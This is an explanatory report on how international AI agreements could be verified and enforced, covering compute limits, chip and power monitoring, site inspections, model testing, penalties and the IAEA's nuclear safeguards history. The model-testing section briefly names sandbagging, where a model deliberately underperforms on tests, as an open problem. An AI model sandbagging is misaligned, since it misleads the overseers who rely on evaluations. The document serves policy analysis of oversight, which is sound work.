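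### Cheaper training

As algorithms improve, dangerous capabilities take less compute to reach and move down this table. MIRI assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

MIRI's draft treaties restrict research partly to slow this down. Parshall uses an estimate that efficiency would grow by about 50% a year under such restrictions, so the same hundredfold fall would take about eleven years. But research is harder to monitor than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning all inputs to AI models and their outputs to catch models doing banned research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so scanning would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster. As AI takes over more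 of the research, algorithms could improve faster than threefold a year, and the limits would become outdated sooner.

An agency could keep lowering its limits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that an expert panel revise them regularly, cutting the limit when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. This would keep the rule relevant, but each cut would bring in smaller sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of the system. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones depend less on the size of a site because they work chip by chip.

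The proposals being compared set their thresholds for an outright ban anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold range matters more for inspection than most of their institutional differences. Baker and colleagues have a more modest and more achievable aim than MIRI. They doubt that any system could hold back a given capability indefinitely, but think verification would let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

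### Checking what declared chips do

The operator of a declared data centre would give inspectors a list of every large job. Inspectors would confirm that the jobs ran as described, then add up the chip-hours they used to see whether the data centre had enough left over for a violation. To confirm a training job, they can rerun randomly chosen segments on chips they trust and compare the results with the operator's records. An operator might fabricate records that pass this test, so Baker and colleagues recommend further tests of the code and data.

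Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. Three of them are technical:

1. Security features in the AI chips themselves could produce signed records of what the chips ran. These would be the most detailed evidence available, but current chips are not secure enough. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the protections of every dedicated security module they got their hands on. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
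2. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. To capture all of that data, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips.
3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals. Operators could add them to existing chips, but the readings would be less precise.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Harack and colleagues think developers could design and install external devices in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years to reach enough data centres.

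Sensors have produced some of the most encouraging results so far. Two earlier studies in 2026 trained software to tell prohibited training from permitted work, and reached 97% and 98% accuracy. Their detection rates fell below 50% against some disguises that were new to the software, although a second test fixed this weakness in one of the studies. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that recorded a chip's electric current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

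Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little data for a reliable rate. If that rate held for 30,000 chips monitored separately, inspectors would face about 80,000 false alarms a day.

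Low limits are hard to check even inside a declared site. The 10²⁴ run from the example would use 1% of the capacity of a 30,000-chip data centre over 96 days. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to have significant margins of error, so they could miss a run of that size. The same sensors could be adequate for a limit of 10²⁶.

### Visiting sites and talking to staff

Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous coverage.

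In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first gives the inspectors its inventory, a facility plan and the names of the people who will accompany them. The inspectors then compare the number of chips with the records and check the serial numbers of a random sample.

Inspectors should do more than read labels, as a criminal case shows. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left the country. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and verify the identity of the people they meet. Even a careful visit mainly establishes that the chips are there, and reveals little about what they were used to compute before the visit.

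Employees may know about violations and could report them to inspectors. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues. Keeping that many people quiet about a violation would be difficult. Under the whistleblower scheme Baker and colleagues describe, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, and would regularly meet inspectors in person. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage them to speak up. Interviews could also expose a violation if employees contradict each other, and limiting the questions to an agreed list of topics would protect unrelated secrets.

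None of this needs new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Reporting one's own government is also far riskier than reporting a company, and an international agency has little power to protect whistleblowers in their home country. Automation reduces the number of potential witnesses because projects need fewer engineers, though Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres.

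National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the inspected state's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other countries find this evidence difficult to check, and the government that gathered it may be unwilling to reveal how it did so.

### Testing the models

A rule about what AI systems can do, rather than how much computation went into them, requires inspectors to test models. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure the operator supplies the right model, keeping the test secure for both sides, and designing tests that measure what matters.

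Cryptography can help inspectors confirm that the model they are testing is identical to the one in use. Some AI chips also offer confidential computing, which lets an approved program work on encrypted data without showing the data to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But these chips may not withstand a determined attack by a major state.

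The third difficulty, the limits of testing, is the hardest to solve. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could, as an open problem. Testing only products on public sale would also miss models that a company or government uses privately. An agency could certify that a model scored below an agreed level on a test, but governments would still have to decide whether that made it safe.

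### The secrecy problem

Inspectors need information that companies and governments have good reasons to withhold. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are valuable enough for rivals to steal, and an AI data centre may also run military or intelligence work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be unacceptable for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

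Some information is less sensitive than it seems. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so declaring the location of data centres should be possible. Code, training data and model weights are a different matter. Harack and colleagues propose to check them without showing them to the other side:

1. The operator's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment to each piece of code and data it uses. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would not match if someone changed them.
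2. The operator later sends the original code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together.
3. The neutral data centre checks that the material matches the commitments.
4. It runs the inspectors' tests, which the operator cannot see.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to do the first step. A device on the data centre's external connection fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. They would not have to trust the AI chips, which matters because neither the United States nor China would trust chips designed by the other.

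Monitoring equipment could itself be used to spy. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs, taking apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limiting how much data they can send. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant devices could even monitor some military data centres, but they would provide no information about sites where they aren't installed.

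About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations met in Berkeley to plan such a system. One participant, nacicankaya, reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on a first version, in which operators declare their work and inspectors check it with add-on devices and a secure computing cluster. They also found the field tiny and short of money and people. The secrecy problem therefore has a plausible technical answer, but no two rival states have tried it. Researchers can build and attack prototypes without a treaty, but installing them in another country's data centres requires at least that country's consent.

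### Who would do the inspecting

Past arms control offers two main models of inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched what left its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses international civil servants as inspectors.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), written during a research sprint in April 2026, compares these arrangements using a Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors came from an international institution in 47.4% of the multilateral cases and 4.9% of the bilateral ones, which works out to 18 of 38 and 3 of 61.

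Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as strong precedent for an inspectorate under a multilateral AI treaty. Two countries can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The precedent is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests, because more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The pattern also supports MIRI's later proposal, in which the United States and China would mainly check each other.

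Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Only bilateral treaties formally protected national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence). They contained all ten clauses against interfering with these means and all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should also leave states free to use national technical means.

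Under one proposal, an agency would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and visit sites when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have historically been unwilling to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid this obstacle, but they would have to be much more reliable than today's sensors, or the agency would waste its inspectors' time on false alarms.

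Andersson Sundén and colleagues also caution against copying arms control too closely. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is strong evidence of a violation, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical weapons have hardly changed since the 1990s, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision.

The third caution is that an AI agency with the same pay and tenure rules as existing inspectorates would probably lose the inspectors it trains to the companies it inspects. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also loses experienced people because it makes staff leave after seven years.

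Technicians can check serial numbers and electricians can look for unexplained power use, so the agency could save its expensive AI researchers for judging code and models. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited private auditors to supplement the American export control agency's limited staff. An international body could do the same, though it would need rules to stop auditors from favouring the companies that pay them. Inspectors' nationality may be a harder problem than who pays them. An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors whom both governments trust, but the Berkeley participants found essentially no community in mainland China working on verifying AI treaties.

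## What could an agency do when it finds a violation?

An inspector who finds an undeclared data centre can write a report, but usually cannot fine the operator or switch off the chips. Governments have to make several decisions before anyone faces a penalty, and research on inspection often omits these decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, write that hidden computing capacity, once found, is "brought under monitoring or dismantled". They do not say who would do this or what would happen if the host government refused, because they consider only technical feasibility.

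### Reporting, declaring and punishing

Enforcement requires three separate acts. A secretariat reports facts, such as the number of chips in a building. A political body of governments declares that those facts amount to a violation. States then impose consequences, such as sanctions. A government that wants to protect itself or an ally can do so by blocking any one of these acts.

A state can most easily block a report by keeping the inspectors out. Both of MIRI's draft agreements let the inspected state reject individual inspectors. The later draft, by Scher and colleagues, also appears to let the United States or China refuse an inspection altogether.

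The ease with which a political body can declare a violation depends partly on the rule. Once inspectors have the records, they can check compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by arithmetic. A rule about dangerous capabilities is easier to dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. An accused government would certainly use this argument in its defence. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals the paper also reviews, would require developers to prove that their models are safe, which would make this defence harder to use.

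Voting rules matter at least as much. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of the Executive Council can find any party in violation, including a permanent member of the Security Council. Under the coalition draft, the United States and China have to agree, so each could presumably block a finding against itself.

Even a council without a veto can only call for sanctions, and each government decides whether to impose them. If the council wants sanctions that bind every country, it has to go to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, where any permanent member can veto them. A finding is still useful without a penalty, because it gives governments that want to act a common public basis for doing so.

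MIRI's drafts are meant to make the process fast. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council then immediately ordered a challenge inspection, inspectors could enter the site about six days after the complaint.

### When cheating pays

In the simplest model of deterrence, a government weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it expects to lose. Cheating does not pay if

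p × C > G

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, C is the cost of the penalty and G is the gain.

Suppose a banned training run would be worth $10 billion to a government, and the penalty is $30 billion in lost trade. The penalty deters the government if the chance of being punished is above one in three. If inspectors catch 80% of violations and punishment always follows, the expected penalty is $24 billion, more than the training run is worth.

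Detection does not always lead to punishment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the political body declares a violation, and then a 50% chance that states act on it. The overall chance of a penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The expected cost falls to $6 billion, and cheating becomes profitable. Perfect inspectors would raise the expected cost only to $7.5 billion, so in this example no improvement in sensors or satellites would be enough to deter cheating unless governments also became more willing to act.

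They could also raise the penalty. With a $100 billion penalty, a chance of punishment just above 10% is enough to deter a government that calculates correctly. But a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would get away with it almost nine times in ten. That may be tolerable for a rule about tariffs, but it is much less so if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

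### A lasting lead

The model assumes that the gain from cheating is limited and that the cheat can still be punished afterwards, but neither is certain with frontier AI. If a government thinks a secret training run would give it a lasting lead worth $1 trillion, even an 80% chance of punishment deters it only if the penalty exceeds $1.25 trillion. A large enough military or economic lead might also protect the cheat from punishment, because other countries would be afraid to impose it.

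The model also leaves out when the violation is found. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier worked example takes 96 days on 30,000 chips. Inspectors who find it on day 30 can ask for it to stop, but by day 97 the trained model would be finished, and the operator could already have copied it and moved it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control the use of the model as well as further training, which requires more invasive measures. The random inspections described earlier have a 95% chance of finding a hidden run within two years, but they might not find it until the last week.

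Inspectors have to find the violation, and governments have to decide and respond, before the violator finishes the prohibited work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to pause frontier development. If one cheats, the other resumes its own development. This penalty needs no vote, and a government has good reason to impose it if recovering its position is worth the cost and risk.

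Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens the time a follower cheating in secret would need to catch up with the leader, from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Gan calculates that once this time falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for it. The agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The proposal Gan tests, from the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause.

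Gan's figures are illustrative. They depend on assumptions, such as computing capacity doubling every six months, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Gan also leaves out the harm from revealing secrets to inspectors, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. Closely matched rivals would have even less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months.

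One way to slow this clock would be to limit the production of new chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten found such limits in only two of the eight proposals they compared. Another is to detect violations faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that if each side could check the other almost in real time, a cheater would have to complete its decisive move within hours to benefit. The same paper warns that rules built into the chips could make matters worse, because a country that had secretly learned to bypass them would gain a head start while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips.

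### Proposed methods

The methods proposed for punishing AI violations, or for bringing a country into an agreement, need the cooperation of different governments:

| Method | Who must cooperate | Would it work against the United States? | Would it work against China? | Is a new treaty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close markets to uncertified countries | Large importing countries | Only if Europe and other large markets acted together | Partly, through exports | No |
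| Withhold AI models | Countries and companies with the best models | No | Very little | No |
| Withhold chips and computing | The US and its partners in the supply chain | Only if those partners turned against it | It would slow development | No |
| Switch off chips remotely | Chipmakers and the countries using the chips | Only with its consent | Only with its consent | Probably, between rivals |
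| Threaten to throttle China | The US | No | Possibly | Not to make the threat |
| Impose economic sanctions | Major trading partners | Very unlikely | Partly, at high cost to both sides | No |
| Sabotage or bomb facilities | One capable state | At the risk of war | At the risk of war | No, but the UN Charter restricts force |

### Closing markets to uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its assessors would check whether a country had put international standards into its own law and could enforce them. The standards could require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies training them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with a leading lab would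 not have to show its secrets to an international inspector.

Member states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Governments already use aviation and financial standards in a similar way to restrict foreign airlines and banks.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. A government that punishes another usually bears the cost itself and hopes that others will join in. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so governments would have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules rather than to enforce them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others could drop the requirement too.

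National trade laws provide the penalty, so the arrangement needs no treaty giving the organisation special powers. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start it. Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which suggests treaties are most likely to achieve their aims when their enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance.

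Market access would be a strong incentive for a Chinese company that wants to sell AI products in Europe or America, but it would matter less to a lab that serves customers at home. Customs officers also cannot stop software at the border the way they can stop a shipment of cars, and Trager and colleagues expect that export controls will need further development to deal with it. A ban on American AI would be even harder, because countries that rely on it would hurt their own businesses.

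The proposal also covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which rival governments would fear most. Certification therefore looks useful for raising commercial safety standards, but it could not enforce a halt agreed between governments.

### Access to models and chips

OpenAI's forum would offer access to models, and the prospect of losing that access could influence a country with no frontier developer of its own, although that country might turn to Chinese models instead. Losing access would matter little to China, which has its own developers, and the United States would be very unlikely to cut itself off.

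Chips give the United States and its partners more leverage. Under the first MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any country outside the treaty. The United States already restricts China's access under its own law. In November 2026 it added a rule on remote access, meaning using chips in a distant data centre over the internet.

Controls like these need neither a treaty nor an international agency. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) says that American chips have helped Chinese developers in their efforts to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Losing those chips would presumably slow those efforts.

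But Bloomfield and Gordon argue that export controls still let important technology reach China while weakening American companies' incentive to invest. The government that imposes the controls can also trade them away. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. By December it had approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, but they think a middle path is more likely than either.

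This uncertainty weakens chip controls as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement. China has little reason to comply if it expects the controls to stay in place whatever it does, or if it expects to buy its way out of them. An agency could report that China was complying, but only the US government could relax the controls in return.

Refusing to sell new chips doesn't affect the chips a country already has. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, which could disable chips after delivery. Other proposals include licences in the chip's firmware (its built-in control software), which a user would have to renew. Either measure would make denying chips much more powerful. But a country that fears its supplier will be reluctant to buy chips the supplier can switch off, so rivals would probably have to agree on who controlled the switch.

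### Bargaining with China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Their subtitle for this bargain is trading "throttling for pacing".

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends rejecting a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. It still favours talks about the most extreme risks, partly because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks.

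Unilateral American pressure that brings China into negotiations may not keep it in the agreement. If the United States lifts its chip controls when the deal begins, it loses much of its leverage as the chips arrive. It could instead release the chips in stages, each after a successful inspection, and stop if China cheated. Both governments need something to lose, so China would also need a way to respond to American cheating. It could restrict exports of the rare earths that electronics makers need, or resume its own frontier development, as in Gan's model.

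### Sanctions and force

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a state could take the "protective actions" described earlier, which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The state would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the threat from AI as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

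Many arms control agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think that the threat of force is central to their agreement, and that clear conditions would strengthen that threat and limit its misuse. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after Iraq failed to comply with weapons inspections.

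In all three cases the target was far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are poor evidence that anyone could enforce an AI agreement against the United States or China in this way. Scher and colleagues also discuss North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

The legal basis is weak too. MIRI's drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and states have long disagreed about whether self-defence allows them to strike first.

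Some strategists think the great powers would sabotage each other's superintelligence projects even without an agreement, an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the argument that China would sabotage an American project rather than let the United States disempower it, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The two countries would then increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, each under threat from the other.

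This form of deterrence needs neither a treaty nor an agency, but it depends on each side judging the other's resolve correctly. If American leaders expected China to back down first, they might carry on. An attack could also come too late, since destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. An agency with no power to punish could still help by showing one side that a site it was preparing to attack was harmless.

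### Penalties under national law

A government can refuse an export licence, ban an unsafe product, freeze assets or fine a company in its territory without waiting for an international body. Existing treaties still limit these actions. An import ban, for example, may break World Trade Organization rules unless it fits an exception such as the one for national security.

In the Brookings commentary on AI companies' standards offer to the G7, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, relies on national enforcement. Wheeler argues that if compliance is voluntary, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He wants governments to accept the offer but extend it from technical matters to the companies' behaviour. Companies might, for example, have to give application developers access to computing power and undergo audits of their conduct. Wheeler expects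 them to prefer purely technical standards, which would give the appearance of accountability without the substance.

Wheeler's commentary cites FATF's blacklist and the Basel Committee's rules for banks as standards with consequences. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974, although Wheeler says G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Wheeler is right that national regulators enforce the committee's rules, and the same approach could work for AI. Each government would write the agreed standards into its own law and penalise companies that broke them. Wheeler does not specify the penalties, and the commentary's examples concern competition more than catastrophic risk.

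National enforcement of this kind could reach American companies even if the US government stayed out, because a European regulator can set conditions for selling in Europe. It could not stop a secret project run by the American or Chinese government. Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development that posed unacceptable risks. National law can already give a regulator that power over companies in its own country, but the regulator would need another country's consent to pause a project there.

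## Did nuclear inspection come before the nuclear treaty?

Nuclear inspection came before the treaty, but in a limited form. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, eight years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect. The agency already had a founding agreement by then, and its inspectors could enter only facilities that governments had offered. The NPT later opened the whole declared nuclear industry of most countries to inspection, but secret facilities remained very hard to find.

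### The Baruch Plan

The first proposals for controlling nuclear energy were far more ambitious than the IAEA. In March 1946, a US government committee concluded that inspection would not be enough if countries kept running their own nuclear programmes. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. Under his version, the authority would also have controlled the world's uranium and punished violators, and no country could have vetoed its decisions. The United States would have destroyed its bombs once the authority was working effectively.

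The Soviet Union replied within days by proposing the opposite sequence. A treaty would first ban nuclear weapons and require the destruction of existing ones within three months of entering into force. Governments would work out the controls only after that. Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA Statute and worked at the agency until 1981, doubts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Stalin or many other rulers would ever have accepted such a transfer of power to an international body. He notes that Moscow particularly objected to losing its veto. Stalin had also already ordered a Soviet bomb.

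In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of reports and inspections similar to the later NPT system, but it would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies thought it too weak. The UN's atomic energy commission gave up in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

The plan failed even though both sides had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Each wanted the other to give something up first. A country leading in AI and a country trying to catch up could easily reach the same deadlock.

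### An agency looking for work

President Eisenhower proposed a less demanding plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and plutonium to an international pool for peaceful use. Governments approved the IAEA Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957.

By then the agency had lost its main purpose. Fischer's *Looking back* lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind, none of which looked likely to happen soon when the agency opened. The most important was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of nuclear material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow.

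The inspection role of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nearly failed early on. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency should not yet set up a division for safeguards, the system that includes inspections. The agency's Board rejected this by 17 votes to 6. That same year the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, police its own use of American supplies. The US representative on the Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The deal went ahead and kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. The Soviet Union and its allies also kept them out.

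The safeguards division's first work was on a Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium, for which the Board approved safeguards in January 1959. Writing new rules for every reactor would have been slow, so in January 1961 the Board adopted a general system for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The system was very cautious. A government could reject individual inspectors, choose their route into the country and send officials to accompany them, and it normally received at least a week's notice.

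In 1962, the year of the Norwegian inspection, the IAEA agreed to safeguard research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo. The United States volunteered four of its own reactors so that the agency could practise on different designs.

The growth of safeguards depended on the superpowers. In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support them. Fischer thinks the main cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's nuclear programme, though better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis also played a part. The Board then extended safeguards to reactors of any size, adopted a much clearer system in 1965, and later added plants that reprocess used fuel or make new fuel.

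The United States also began to require IAEA safeguards in its nuclear supply agreements, except those with EURATOM. All customers other than Japan objected at first, but they needed American supplies. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

The legal basis for inspection changed at each stage:

| Period | Legal basis | What inspectors could enter |
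|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | IAEA Statute alone | Nothing |
| 1959–60 | Statute and a one-off arrangement with Japan | One research reactor |
| From 1961 | Statute, the 1961 rules and an agreement with each state | Smaller reactors that states submitted |
| From 1965 | Statute, the 1965 rules and an agreement with each state | Submitted reactors of any size; reprocessing plants from 1966 and fuel factories from 1968 |
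| From 1972 | NPT and a comprehensive agreement with each state | Plants holding declared nuclear material; other places through special inspections |
| From 1991, in Iraq only | Security Council resolutions | Any site, without notice |
| From 1997 | Additional Protocol, for states that accept it | More sites, at short notice |

### What the treaty's negotiators gained

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The negotiators did not have to design an inspectorate. Article III, as quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, instead refers to the IAEA Statute and "the Agency's safeguards system".

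The agency's early work also saved time later. From 1967 its experts studied how to track nuclear material through an entire national industry. Ten inspectors tested their methods at an American reprocessing plant. Staff drafted a complete model agreement and rehearsed the negotiation with Finland. The Director General sent a draft to member states six days after the NPT entered into force, and a committee of 48 countries settled the terms in about eight months. By comparison, the Board had earlier needed two years to get from its first Japanese reactor to a system that covered only small reactors.

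But despite their experience, inspectors had no right to enter anywhere new. Every state had to conclude another agreement, and the industrial countries bargained hard. EURATOM wanted to apply the safeguards itself and leave the IAEA to make spot checks. Japan and the EURATOM members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the NPT until they knew the terms, and their agreements took effect only in 1977. The new system also limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" within each plant, which in this respect gave inspectors less freedom than they had before the treaty.

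There is also little sign that the agency's existence produced the NPT. Fischer attributes the growing support for binding commitments to the missile crisis and to the French and Chinese nuclear tests. Latin American governments responded to the crisis with their own treaty in 1967. Mexico accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities under that treaty in 1968, before the NPT was in force. One country therefore had full safeguards before the NPT, but under another substantive treaty.

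### How safeguards work

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and keeps accounts of every transfer. The IAEA divides the plants into "material balance areas" and checks each one with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors count, weigh and sample the nuclear material and compare the results with the accounting records. Between visits, cameras record activity around the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

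The agency bases its goals on how much material a country would need for a first bomb. It calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors also have to detect missing material early enough for governments to respond, so they should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month.

Counting works well for whole fuel rods but less well for liquids and powders. In the test at the American reprocessing plant, inspectors accounted for all but 0.3% of the material. At a plant separating 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the same percentage error would be 24 kilograms, enough for three bombs. Inspectors therefore need cameras and seals to support the accounts.

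Governments also made sure inspection would not interfere much with business. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a critical set of slides on the agency, quotes the rule that safeguards should "avoid hampering" a state's economic and technological development. The rule limits what inspectors can do, but industrial countries would probably not have accepted the system without it.

If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection at an undeclared site. The inspection requires the state's consent, but the Board can order the state to admit the inspectors and can report a refusal to the Security Council. The agency had never used this power at an undeclared site before the 1991 Gulf War.

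### Iraq

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in February 1972. Inspectors later visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad twice a year and found its declared uranium in order. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb at the same site, behind a high bank of earth. Iraq secretly developed three methods of enriching uranium. Fischer reports that the programme would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion.

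Inspectors discovered the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War. The Security Council ordered the inspections, and Iraq agreed to let inspectors move freely and without notice. Iraqi officials still obstructed the teams, and once held inspectors in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand over documents. In July 1991 the Board found Iraq in violation of its agreement, its first such finding against any country. By September 1994, inspectors had made 634 visits to 151 sites.

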